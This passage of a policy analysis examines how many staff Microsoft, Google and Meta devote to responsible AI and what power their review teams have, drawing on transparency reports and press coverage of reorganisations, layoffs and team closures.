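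The 400 also worked in research, policy, engineering, sales and other functions. Some were experts in a particular subject, and others built "compliance motions", Microsoft's term for routine procedures for following its rules. All of these jobs may be necessary in a company that sells AI to thousands of customers, but the total counts a salesperson who checks that a customer's plan is permitted the same as a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in a model, and Microsoft did not say how many of each it had.

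### The 4 per cent estimate

The Center for AI Policy's estimate that about 4 per cent of Microsoft's AI staff work on responsibility depends on two assumptions, one about working hours and one about the size of the company's AI workforce. Its 300 full-time equivalents are what results if exactly 200 people work full time and the other 200 give half their time. Microsoft supplied the first number, at least as a minimum, but the half is a guess. With the Center's figure of 7,133 AI employees as the denominator throughout, different guesses give these shares:

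| Time given by part-time members | May 2023 count | May 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| One day a week | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Half their time | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Four days a week | 4.3% | 5.2% |

Changing the guess about part-time work moves the share by less than two percentage points in either year. Uncertainty about the full-time figure has a smaller effect. If 250 people rather than 205 worked full time on responsible AI and the others spent half their time on it, the 2024 share would rise from 4.3 to 4.6 per cent. The Center's result is therefore about right for the numerator it used, and no reasonable assumption about working hours would raise the share from 4 to 10 per cent.

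The weaker part of the estimate is the denominator, the size of Microsoft's AI workforce. That figure dates from March 2023, so it belongs with the May 2023 count, which gives a share of 3.4 per cent if half-time work is assumed. Pairing it with the count in the 2024 report assumes that the AI workforce did not grow over the rest of 2023, when Microsoft was adding generative AI to many of its products. Growth of about 28 per cent would have kept the share at 3.4 per cent, and faster growth would have lowered it even as the responsible AI staff expanded. Microsoft has the figures to settle this but did not publish them with its headcount.

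The result is also strictly a ratio rather than a share, because some people in the numerator may not be in the denominator. The responsible AI community includes people in sales and policy, whom an outside estimate of AI employees may well have left out. If so, the true share of AI staff who work on responsibility is lower than the ratio.

People outside the responsible AI community also do a good deal of Microsoft's safety work. For Copilot Health, a service released in 2026 that answers health questions using a person's medical records, Microsoft reported that over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries took part in the evaluation, along with members of the public. The same report counted ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, plus eight firms and government institutes that helped Microsoft assess severe risks such as biological and cyber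 weapons. Product teams must also run their own risk assessments. This work may not appear in a count of responsible AI staff, so the 4 per cent share is a poor measure of total safety effort, though it fairly measures how many specialists Microsoft had for each AI employee. There is no accepted standard for how large the share should be, so the figure would be most useful as a trend, which requires the same calculation every year.

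### Reviews, tests and training after 2024

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the people who work on responsible AI in its key takeaways and governance pages, but does not give their number there. The governance pages of the 2026 edition have no total either, although Microsoft wrote there that it had "deepened" its investment in the staff who build custom AI systems for customers.

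The company also changed what it meant by the community. In 2025 Microsoft distinguished a Responsible AI Governance Community from the larger responsible AI community. The governance community consisted of the central Office of Responsible AI and a network inside the divisions, where corporate vice presidents were accountable for their groups' compliance, "Division Leads" ran the process for them, and lead Champions passed requirements on to the teams. The larger community also included the engineers who build responsible AI tools, researchers and the AI Red Team. The 2026 report describes the people and processes under the heading "Responsible AI Governance Community". A total under that name would probably not be comparable with the 400, because it could leave out the researchers and the red team.

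Microsoft went on publishing other figures, mostly about activity.

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on responsible AI | over 400 | no total in the governance pages | no total in the governance pages |
| Champions | over 140 | no total in the governance pages | no total in the governance pages |
| Sensitive Uses cases | 300 in 2023 | share of generative AI only (77%) | over 450 in the year to June 2026 |
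| Generative AI release cases | no annual total in the release section | over 1,300 in 2024 | nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026 |
| AI Red Team operations | no annual total in the red-teaming section | 67 in 2024 | over 100 in 2025 |
| Staff who completed ethics training with a responsible AI module | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The Sensitive Uses programme has the longest record. In 2024 Microsoft counted over 900 submissions since 2019, and by the 2026 report the total had passed 1,900. If the earlier total ran to the end of 2023, about 1,000 submissions arrived over the next two and a half years, roughly 550 in the first eighteen months and over 450 in the last twelve. On that assumption, the pace rose from 25 cases a month in 2023 to about 31 and then to about 38. A central team could plausibly absorb this steady growth with modest hiring.

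The number of ordinary release reviews grew faster. Experts reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in a year, almost double the 2024 figure. With about 250 working days in a year, that is an increase from around five cases a day to ten. Unless the number of reviewers also doubled, each case received less expert time on average.

That could be a sensible result. Microsoft noted that in 2024 more of the cases came from product teams replacing the model behind an existing application, which may need less scrutiny than a new product. The company also launched an internal tool that puts its requirements into a single workflow, and it trained a wider network of employees, including Champions, to prepare product teams before they met the experts. Like the automatic routing of cases in the 2026 report, these changes reduce the work that reaches an expert. They could also let a company handle twice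 the cases with the same staff or fewer. The number of reviews goes up in all of these situations, so it cannot replace the missing headcount.

The AI Red Team's workload is similarly hard to judge. The team ran 67 operations in 2024 and over 100 in 2025, but operations can be large or small, and Microsoft did not give the size of the team or the length of a typical operation. Microsoft also reported that its security response centre, which handles flaws and incidents that people report, received over 11,000 AI-related submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them to full safety or security cases. Without the number of staff who sort these submissions and the time they take, readers cannot tell whether the centre is keeping up.

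The training figure is the least informative about safety staff. Microsoft reported that by the end of 2023, 99 per cent of all employees had completed a required business ethics course that included a module on responsible AI. The figure was the same on 22 January 2025 and in the 2026 report. Completion rates for compulsory courses are almost always close to 100 per cent, so the figure has little room to rise if the company makes a greater effort and would hardly fall if it lost its specialists. It does measure whether staff across Microsoft have heard of the policy, which matters because product teams have to recognise a risky use before they can report it.

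The more specialised training figures are also hard to interpret. In 2024, seven sessions on responsible AI in an internal learning series drew 6,798 attendees in total, presumably counting people once for each session they attended. From January 2026, over 45 sessions in another programme reached more than 4,000. The average audience was about 970 in the first programme and 90 in the second. The lower attendance does not show a drop in effort, because the programmes differ and smaller classes may well teach more.

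Microsoft still counts people in some places. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite its internal rules for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, before the 2026 report. Workshops on the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, drew over 3,000 engineers. Both figures are counts of participants, some of whom may have taken part for only an hour.

Microsoft may have dropped the headcount from its key takeaways after 2024 because the total had stopped growing, because it decided that a figure mixing full-time experts with part-time Champions confused readers, or because it found the new structure hard to count. Companies usually publish flattering numbers, as Microsoft did in 2024, so the omission is some evidence that the headcount had become less flattering. That evidence is weak because Microsoft had other flattering numbers it could publish instead.

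The lack of a newer count is most clearly a problem when Microsoft cuts jobs. In 2023, outsiders could compare the seven people from Ethics and Society with a total of 350. For the company-wide layoffs of 2025, they have a count from 2024, and the governance pages of the two later reports don't give a newer one. A rise in reviews would not rule out a loss of responsible AI staff, and a list of laid-off job titles would not identify the Champions, whose titles usually describe their main job.

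### What a review can stop

Microsoft's reports contain better evidence about whether reviewers can hold back a product than about staffing, though most of it is in the case studies.

Microsoft said in 2024 that, as the last step before a generative AI release, senior experts examine a product team's tests and safeguards and "make any further recommendations or requirements before products are launched". It also said that its Sensitive Uses team sets "mitigation requirements" for each project, and added in 2025 that these often go beyond the general rules in the Responsible AI Standard. So the team can impose conditions, although in its 2026 report the company described the programme mainly as a source of guidance.

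Smart Impression, for example, drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The Sensitive Uses team reviewed it and found that a draft might include findings the radiologist had not made. According to Microsoft, the product team added several safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements. The feature is off by default, and no draft can enter a patient's record until a radiologist has checked and approved it. Microsoft then tried it on 40,000 reports with over 100 radiologists before releasing it more widely. These conditions slow the user down, which product managers usually try to avoid, so the product team probably gave something up to meet the requirements.

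Microsoft made similar changes in other cases. Before it released a voice feature for its Copilot assistant in October 2024, the Sensitive Uses team organized attacks on the feature by internal and external testers. The product team then built a check that blocks any spoken output that strays too far from the voices a user can choose, to stop the system from imitating a real person. For an image generator released in 2025, Microsoft made the filter for pictures of children more sensitive and accepted that it would wrongly block some harmless images. In May 2026, Microsoft opened Copilot Health only to selected adults in the United States, to match the people in the team's research.

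The reports come closest to describing a decision about timing in their account of Phi, a family of small language models. The team that built the models repeatedly tested and retrained them, and after several rounds the Phi 3 models produced on average 75 per cent less harmful content. Microsoft wrote that it worked with responsible AI experts "to determine when the models were sufficiently safe for release". This suggests that the experts had some say over the date, but it does not show what would have happened if the developers had wanted to release a model that the experts considered unready.

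All of these products reached customers, so the case studies can show reviewers changing a product but not stopping one. Companies naturally choose case studies from products they have released, and describing an abandoned one could reveal business plans. The sections on release decisions in the three reports do not give the number of releases that reviewers refused, delayed or sent back.

Microsoft bans some uses of AI whatever a reviewer thinks. To comply with the European Union's AI Act, it sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find any system that might involve a banned practice, such as social scoring, and added the bans to its internal list of restricted uses. Under a new part of the Responsible AI Standard covering other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys, a deployment in a restricted category "cannot proceed". That is an unambiguous veto, but it comes from the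 rule, and staff decide only whether a case falls under it. Most products fall outside the restricted categories, and their outcome depends on negotiation.

Microsoft's reports give little detail about negotiation. When experts find gaps, Microsoft wrote in 2024, they work with product teams and leaders to "agree on further mitigations and next steps". The company did not say who decides if they fail to agree. The Responsible AI Council might, but it meets quarterly, and by 2026 the experts were seeing about ten generative AI cases every working day. Its members include the corporate vice presidents responsible for compliance in their own groups, so some would be judging their own groups' products. The board committee that oversees the programme receives regular reports, but the governance pages describe no role for it in individual launches. Employees who object can use the company's whistleblower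 process, which Microsoft updated in the past year to cover AI concerns. The number of AI complaints and their outcomes would show whether staff trust the process.

Microsoft already publishes outcomes for the cases its security response centre handled in 2025. Of these, 28 per cent were not a vulnerability, 13 per cent involved harm caused by AI output, and in 4.5 per cent staff could not reproduce the problem. A similar table for the 2,500 release cases could show what share passed unchanged, had to add safeguards or did not launch. Microsoft should have at least part of this data, because the internal tool it introduced in 2024 already tracks which teams have completed the company's requirements.

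## Google's AI Principles progress reports and its review teams

Google's reports include examples of projects that the company turned down or put on hold, which Microsoft's case studies lack. They contain less about how many people did the reviewing. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 and issued a progress report on them in each of the next five years. The reports of February 2025 and February 2026 have different titles and mostly give different figures.

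Google's Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the principles, is easy to confuse with a separate group in the company's research division that studied fairness and other ethical problems in AI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the research group together until their disputed departures in December 2020 and February 2021, respectively.

### How the reviews worked

Six months after publishing the principles, Google described a review structure with three core groups. One, the responsible innovation team, handled daily operations and the first assessment of each case. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* reported that some of those first assessments had led Google to change its research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading).

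Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes how any employee could request a review of a product, research paper or partnership. The central team also searched planned projects and customer deals for risky ones. Reviewers assessed each case against the principles and earlier decisions, consulting specialists when needed. The project team then adjusted its plans, and leaders approved the changes. A senior council of executives handled the hardest cases and had "options to significantly change or stop the project".

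Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a three-tier structure. The first tier was made up of specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety who worked inside the product teams. The second was the Responsible Innovation team and several review committees. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives.

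The most precisely defined decision-making power in any of the reports belonged to a committee in Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to businesses. Its four members, all senior executives, reviewed custom AI projects for customers and had to agree unanimously on every decision. Any one of them could therefore hold up a deal, at least until someone escalated it. The ethics specialists advised the committee but had no vote.

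Google's committees have used their powers to restrict products. In 2018 the executive council backed a proposal by Google Cloud not to offer general-purpose facial recognition, despite the possible business. The council later decided against open-sourcing the company's text-to-speech models because people could misuse them. In 2019 a Cloud committee reviewed products that would judge people's creditworthiness and concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, they could disadvantage people by gender or race. The deal committee then declined many custom projects of this kind, and in 2020 Google Cloud paused all of them. The pause was still in force when Google published its 2021 report. Google chose these examples itself, but they are better evidence than a description of the review process, because customers and competitors would notice if the company sold the products anyway.

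Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reports that the company blocked its models from generating pictures of people, even in internal tests, because reviewers had identified so many possible harms. The testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then showed that existing software could filter out realistic faces, and Google allowed other images of people. Google still did not release its Imagen model to the public, partly because the model's pictures reproduced stereotypes.

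A year later, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) described how the company had weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and decided to make image generation available with "strict testing and clear guardrails". Google also approved an automatic dubbing service that matches a speaker's lips to a new language, at first only for research and education. Both decisions may have been reasonable, since the filters had improved. But most of the reviewers' decisions in the 2023 report are approvals with conditions, whereas the earlier reports included several plain refusals.

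Over the same years Google required review for a wider range of projects. In 2020 most reviews began when an employee requested one or the central team selected a project. In 2021 the executive council decided that Google should not launch any large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, without a full review. LaMDA, one of the company's first conversational models, had gone through eleven reviews by the 2022 report. By 2023 Google was reviewing every generative AI project.

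### What Google counted

Google changed its measures often enough that few of them run for more than two reports.

| Report | Reviews | People | Who settled the hardest cases | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over 100 by the end of 2018 | about six full-time staff when the team began in 2018 | council of executives | over 10,000 trained on unfair bias |
| 2020 | "hundreds" since the 2019 report | central team of full- and part-time staff, no total | senior council, able to stop a project | over 10,000 took the AI Principles course |
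| 2021 | no total in the governance chapter | "hundreds" in an "ecosystem"; research group "growing to 200" | Advanced Technology Review Council | over 19,000 took AI Principles courses |
| 2022 | "hundreds" by the central team | central team "expanded", no total; 423 volunteer advisers | "executive accountability", no council described | over 20,000 tried a set of puzzles |
| 2023 | over 500 | over 1,000 employees giving feedback | "senior-management oversight" | about 1,800 finished a new course |
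| 2025 | no total in the governance pages | no total in the governance pages | executive reviewers | no staff figure in the summary of results |
| 2026 | no total | no total | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, for models | no staff figure |

Google's 2021 report gives the only figure in the series for the original size of the Responsible Innovation team. Google wrote that the team had started with "half a dozen full time employees" and that hundreds of employees across dozens of teams now made up an internal "ecosystem" supporting the principles. The second figure doesn't show how much the team grew, because it counts anyone in the company whose work supports the principles, including lawyers and privacy staff with other main duties. Google did not give the team's current size in 2021, or in 2022, when it said the team had expanded.

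The fastest growth was among volunteers. Google allows employees to spend up to a fifth of their working time on a project they choose, if their manager agrees. In its 2022 report, Google wrote that the number of "Principles Pioneers", who advised on AI ethics under this arrangement, had risen by more than 460 per cent, from 75 to 423. If every Pioneer used the whole allowance, the programme provided about 85 full-time equivalents in 2022, up from 15, but they may have used much less of it.

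These volunteers worked in 98 offices around the world and looked for fairness and human rights problems that reviewers in one country might miss. The following year, Google reported feedback from over 1,000 employees in 39 countries and regions, who spoke more than 85 languages. It did not describe them as advisers or say how much time they gave, so the figure does not show that the volunteer group grew further from 423.

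The number of reviews is the most useful series, though Google gave only one number after 2018. In 2023 it "more than doubled" its reviews to over 500. If the total was not far above 500, Google's "hundreds" of reviews in 2022 probably numbered about 250 or fewer. Part of the increase came from Google requiring a review of every generative AI project in a year when it was adding generative AI to many of its products. Five hundred reviews a year is about two every working day, but Google did not say how many reviewers it had.

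Google wrote in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that reviewers could draw on lessons from "thousands" of reviews since 2019, which does not fit with these figures. The post describes ProFair, a fairness-testing programme that started in late 2021. If Google wrote it in 2022, even 2,000 reviews would mean an average of about 500 a year from 2019, roughly twice the likely rate in 2022. The larger figure may include reviews by Google Cloud and other divisions, or short consultations, while the 2022 and 2023 reports may count only formal reviews. Google did not explain the difference.

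Every report up to 2023 includes training figures, but for different courses. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) counted people trained on unfair bias in machine learning. In July 2020 Google reported that more than 800 employees had taken a course on technology ethics, and the 2020 report gave a figure of over 10,000 for a one-hour online course on the AI Principles. The 2021 figure of 19,000 is a two-year total for AI Principles courses. The puzzle game had passed 20,000 participants by the 2022 report, and Google gave "more than 20,000" again in 2023.

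Two smaller programmes required more of participants. Groups of employees worked through ethical problems in their own projects at "Moral Imagination" workshops, which began with 15 teams in 2021 and had reached more than 34 groups by 2022. A six-month ethics fellowship accepted 27 of 191 applicants in its first year, according to Google, and had trained 50 fellows by 2022. These numbers are far smaller than 20,000, but they are probably a better measure of how many employees had learned to recognise a difficult case.

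The figure 19,000 appears again in the summary of results in Google's 2025 report, this time as the number of security professionals who had answered an online questionnaire about risks to AI systems. The same summary lists $120 million for AI education around the world. Neither figure concerns the training of Google's own staff.

### The ethics researchers and the promise of 200

Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google had terminated Gebru and, months later, Mitchell after a disagreement over their research paper on large language models. It added that Google disputes this account. On 18 February 2021, Grant and Bass reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google had brought its responsible AI teams together under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise them.

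Google's 2020 report does not mention the dispute in its overview or its pages on internal processes, and the company may have finished it before Gebru left. The 2021 report mentions an exit in one sentence, which begins "after a prominent researcher left Google in the past year". The sentence does not name the researcher, and "left" does not specify whether she resigned or Google dismissed her. It refers to one person, although both leaders of the team had gone.

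In the rest of that sentence, Google wrote that it had then changed its review process for research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, assigned personnel specialists to review certain sensitive exits, and more than doubled the staff of its employee retention team. It also wrote that it had merged "dozens" of research and technical teams into one organisation. In its next official report, Google thus acknowledged the reorganisation under Croak and gave a version of the events that had led to it.

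When Emerging Tech Brew asked in June 2022 whether Google had changed its review process for research papers, the company declined to say, although it had announced the change in its own report some months earlier. Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist on the ethics team until February 2022, called the process "arbitrary" and said that a paper's reception depended heavily on which reviewer it got. Her complaint also shows that a review can restrain the people who look for problems as well as those who build products. The 2020 report had already listed research papers among the things employees could submit for a principles review. It described a case in which reviewers let researchers publish a paper on fooling deepfake detection software, but not the model they had used.

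At a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2021, Croak promised that Google would double the research group to 200 people and spend more on its work over the following years. Croak gave no timetable or budget. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise employee walkouts at Google in 2018, pointed out at the time that the company was promising to double a group it had just "very publicly decimated".

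In its 2021 report, Google described the merged group, called Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology, as "growing to 200 experts", which repeated the target without giving a current number. In June 2022 the company declined to give Emerging Tech Brew a timetable or figures for staff or funding over the previous year. Hanna said that doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that Google was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI" and increasing its investment. Both statements could be true, since a group can grow without doubling. Google had set no deadline for its promise, and Hanna left nine months after it was made, so she could not speak for the months after February 2022.

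Even a confirmed total of 200 would have been hard to interpret because Google kept changing which teams were in the group. Google's report referred to dozens of merged teams, but Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, told Emerging Tech Brew that there had originally been five or six. Google had also moved the accessibility team from the ethics department to another part of the company. Merging teams or moving one out can change a group's headcount even if nobody joins or leaves the company, so a promise to hire 100 new specialists would have been easier to check.

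Google does not appear to have reported meeting the target. The governance chapters of the 2022 and 2023 reports do not give the group's size, although the 2022 report credits its researchers with helping to test a new ten-point scale of skin tones. The 2026 report gives no total for any safety or ethics team.

Former members of the group doubted that its size mattered much. Dylan Baker, a software engineer who left along with Hanna, said that no amount of money for the team would change "the power dynamics". Blake Lemoine, an engineer still in the division but by his own account on paid leave, said that teams outside the research organisation did not need an ethics review from it. He said his colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve a product, and if they failed, the product went ahead. Teams at YouTube and Safe Search sought the group out, but he described them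 as exceptions. On the whole, he thought Google was moving in the right direction.

Lemoine's remark shows that the research group behind Google's only numerical staffing promise had no formal power over products. It does not concern the Responsible Innovation team, so it does not show that Google's principles reviews were optional. Doshi defended the reorganisation on other grounds, saying that it gave the researchers a single mission and more visibility among senior managers, and that it had helped Google produce model cards more automatically.

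### The Responsible Innovation team moves twice

Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. In that year's report, Google called the move a "milestone moment" that would bring more centralised governance across its products. Working in a compliance office can help reviewers because they do not answer to the managers whose products they assess.

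The central team also adopted a more formal method for rating risk. Reviewers multiplied the estimated severity, likelihood and frequency of a harm to get its risk before any safeguards, and used the result to decide which cases needed most attention. They also considered the harm of not launching, such as a diagnostic tool never reaching the patients who needed it. Google listed the possible results as approval, approval with recommendations, or "more holistic rework". The list has no outright refusal, although Google explained in the same report why it was holding back Imagen. The company also wrote that most reviews ended in approval to launch on condition that the team seeking approval applied the reviewers' suggestions. This gives a rough indication of review outcomes, for which Microsoft has not published figures from its own release reviews.

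In the 2023 report, Google wrote that it was working to "integrate and expand" many of its AI Principles operations "across different functions". It was also merging AI reviews into the system it uses to manage all its risks, so that checks within each division would catch problems first. The governance chapter refers to "central teams" and "AI governance teams" but does not name the Responsible Innovation team.

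In January 2024 Jen Gennai left Google's responsible AI innovation team, which she had founded and led, and Google moved 90 per cent of the team's members to the trust and safety team in its global affairs division. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* called Gennai's departure sudden and reported that employees questioned whether Google could keep to its goal of developing AI responsibly.

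The 2023 report mentions events as late as December 2023, so Google was finishing it shortly before the split. Its sentence about different functions is the closest the reports come to an official explanation of the split, and there is a reasonable case for it. Reviews had doubled in a year, and a small central team would have struggled to examine every generative AI project as their number grew. Trust and safety already had staff who worked across Google's products and knew how people abused them.

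The 90 per cent figure comes without a total, so it does not show how many people moved or how many were in the remaining 10 per cent. It suggests that Google mainly relocated the team's jobs. It does not show whether the reviewers kept their old duties, or what happened to a review when its author had a new manager with other priorities. A trust and safety team usually asks whether people could misuse a product or whether its output breaks a policy. The Responsible Innovation team had also asked whether Google should build a product at all, as with credit scoring.

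Google's next report, published in February 2025, did not mention the split in its foreword or governance pages. Those sections also no longer gave the number of principles reviews, just over a year after Google announced that it had doubled. The 2025 and 2026 reports both open with a foreword by Laurie Richardson, the head of trust and safety, which fits the team's new place in the company. Google's reports disclosed the 2022 move but not the larger change that followed.

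The principles that reviewers apply changed in the same period. The reports from 2020 to 2023 listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was testing a method for judging borderline surveillance cases against that list. The 2025 report describes updated principles built around bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, without including the list. The central test it gives is whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, which gives reviewers a weaker basis for objecting to a project than a banned category does.

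### Launch decisions and Google DeepMind's safety staff

Google's 2025 report describes safety review as part of the launch decision. Executives "with expertise in responsible AI" examine test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch, and also oversee the company's safety rules. The Launch Review forum's power to approve models indicates that Google still required approval at a fixed point in 2026. This arrangement may give safety concerns more influence than a separate team's advice did, but the outcome depends on who sits on these bodies.

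The two latest reports show growth in testing. The Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacks Google's products to find harmful output, had carried out over 150 exercises by the 2025 report and completed over 350 in 2025 alone. Google also formed a Novel AI Testing team to test new kinds of systems, such as AI agents. Neither report gives the size of either team, and Google wrote in 2026 that automated attacks supported the human testers, so the increase in exercises may not reflect more staff.

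None of this gives the number of people at Google DeepMind who study severe risks from future systems. Google DeepMind's 2023 response to the UK government described security teams, and Google's 2026 report has a section on preparing for artificial general intelligence but no number of researchers. The total could vary widely depending on which of the work in that report is counted. A narrow count would include only the researchers who study how to keep such systems under control, who in April 2025 published a plan that assumed highly capable AI could exist by 2030. A broader count would add the staff who test Gemini models for dangerous abilities, and a still broader one would add the people who work on robot safety or train models to follow content policies.

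Outside experts make it even harder to count the people who work on safety. Before releasing AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules, Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 external experts in fields such as virology and national security. A council of senior internal experts then gave further feedback on the assessment. Counting only the employees on a safety team would leave out much of the expertise involved in assessing such a model.

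Google publishes a count of its safety research papers, but the count is no steadier than the headcounts. In 2021 the company reported more than 500 papers on responsible innovation since 2018. In 2023 it described a database of more than 200 publications on responsible AI since 2012, and in 2025 it counted more than 300 on AI responsibility and safety. The reported total fell between 2021 and 2023 even though the second count covered a longer period, so it must have depended on which papers Google chose to include.

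## Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta had two central teams that worked on the harms its products might cause. It closed the Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and the Responsible AI team in November 2023. Meta published long descriptions of both teams' work but not their headcounts, so the available figures come from journalists. It has since automated much of its product risk review, which makes staff numbers even harder to interpret.

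### Responsible Innovation, 2018 to 2022

Margaret Stewart, the vice president who helped to found the Responsible Innovation team, compared it to a general practitioner in *Breadth & depth* (2021). Product teams consulted it early in the design process, through office hours or a longer "Foresight Workshop". Its members, whose backgrounds included anthropology, ethics and civil rights, helped them identify who might misuse a product or be harmed by it. They used a list of ten topics, such as safety, well-being and economic security, and then brought in specialists. Other teams reviewed products for privacy and safety before launch. Stewart did not mention any power to delay a product, so the team's role was advisory.

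*Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud* (Axios, 2021) called the team "small". *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that it had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, when Meta closed it the following year. Meta told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would reassign most of them but could not guarantee everyone a job. *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* (CNET) reported that most would continue similar work elsewhere in the company. Two months before the closure, Meta had announced its first fall in revenue since going public, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink.

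According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, Meta said that teams devoted to specific issues worked better than a single team. Fifteen months earlier, Stewart had argued nearly the opposite. She wrote that Facebook already had specialists in privacy and safety, and had created the central team because somebody needed to look at the whole picture early on. Both arguments are reasonable, but moving generalists into specialist teams loses the advantage Stewart described, even if they all keep their jobs.

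The evidence therefore mostly suggests that the same people moved, though an unknown number left. Meta did not later publish how many had found new posts or what they did there.

### A team that shrank before it closed

The Responsible AI team dealt only with AI systems. *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (Kloumann and Tannen, March 2021) says that Facebook had created the team "several years ago" and that the Fairness team was part of it. Press accounts date the Responsible AI team to 2020, perhaps because it became larger or more formal then. Facebook (2021) described it that June as a "dedicated, cross-disciplinary" team within its AI organisation, and compared it to the teams that led its privacy and content-enforcement work.

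The team built Fairness Flow, a set of tools engineers use to detect some kinds of statistical bias in AI models. It also wrote a framework for rating how well a product handled fairness, which product teams in the AI organisation were starting to include in their goals. This could have given the team more influence than advice alone, since companies tend to judge managers by their goals. Facebook hoped eventually to require similar goals of every product team. The team did not run launch reviews. It had only begun to develop an AI impact assessment, which Facebook hoped would "complement" its existing launch reviews.

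In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, broke up its central AI organisation. Meta (2022) explained that centralisation had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products, so the product groups would now own their AI systems. The Responsible AI team instead joined Social Impact, a department that develops tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. This separated the team from the people who built the systems it was meant to influence. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI, also left in June.

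Meta (2023) published a progress update in January, signed by Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI, and others. It credited the work to a team whose mission was to "help ensure that AI at Meta benefits people and society", and gave no headcount. One of the main projects was the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees a housing advertisement so that the audience more closely matches the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta had designed the system as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice.

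By October 2023, *Insider* was reporting that the team had shifted towards legal compliance. *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a Benzinga summary produced partly with AI tools, relayed *Insider*'s findings that the team had started with 30 people in 2020, grown to nearly 40, and shrunk to an estimated 25 after the merger with Social Impact and later staff reductions. One employee described its work as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti told *Insider* that the change of focus was "reasonable", though not everyone had welcomed it. The housing system may illustrate what he meant, because a legal obligation can force a product change that advice would not.

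The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team*, describing the same *Insider* report, said the team's headcount had halved, but a fall from its peak of 40 people to 25 is 37.5 per cent. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reported separately that Meta had laid off some of the team's members earlier in 2023.

The Responsible AI team is the clearest case at Meta of a central safety or ethics team shrinking. The evidence comes from unnamed employees and an estimate, but a small error in either figure would not explain such a large decline.

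### Three weeks in autumn 2023

In the policy that the UK government published on 27 October 2023, Meta wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" to support work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. On 18 November, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team.

Only that sentence named the team. Most of the policy described work that could carry on without it.

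| What Meta relied on in its policy | Link to the Responsible AI team |
|---|---|
| Continuing investment in the Responsible AI Team | Named |
| 22 existing system cards, which explain to the public how an AI system works, and two new ones | Not named, but *Insider* credited the team with over 20 |
| A decade of work by FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group | None: FAIR was a separate group |
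| Attacks on the Llama 2 language model by employees, contract workers and outside firms, including tests for help with weapons | Not stated: Meta did not say which teams the employees came from |
| Privacy review of the data used to train Llama 2 | None: a company-wide process |
| Limits on access to unreleased models, and programmes to detect insider threats | None stated |

The closure did not undo most of Meta's commitments to the UK government, because the team's stated focus was fairness and accountability in products, whereas the summit was mainly about severe risks from the most capable models. A better criticism of the sentence is that it was already misleading when Meta published it. The team had shrunk from nearly 40 people to about 25, which made it a poor example of continuing investment unless Meta was measuring investment by spending rather than staff.

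A Meta spokesperson confirmed the break-up. Most members moved to the Generative AI product division, which Meta had formed that February, and some moved to AI Infrastructure, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* reported that, according to Meta, the team members would continue to work on preventing harms from AI. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said those in the generative AI unit would still support responsible AI work across the company, and that the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder.

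Carvill's argument has merit because the team had spent over a year in a department that made tools for charities, and Meta was now putting most of its members beside the people building its chatbots. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that there was "definitely some logic" to moving ethics staff closer to engineers, since both could learn from each other's goals and constraints. But he recommended that companies also keep a separate governance layer for risk, legal and compliance oversight. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta might be expecting new laws and might think complying with them would matter more than advice from an internal ethics team. Meta did not respond to TechTarget.

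The evidence suggests that Meta reassigned staff when it closed the team. Meta said where they would go, and none of these reports describes new layoffs at that point. But "most" of 25 people could be as few as 13, and Meta did not say exactly how many moved or how much of their time they would still spend on responsible AI. The 2023 layoffs that reduced the team were a separate event that came before the November transfer.

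### A frontier framework and a smaller AI unit

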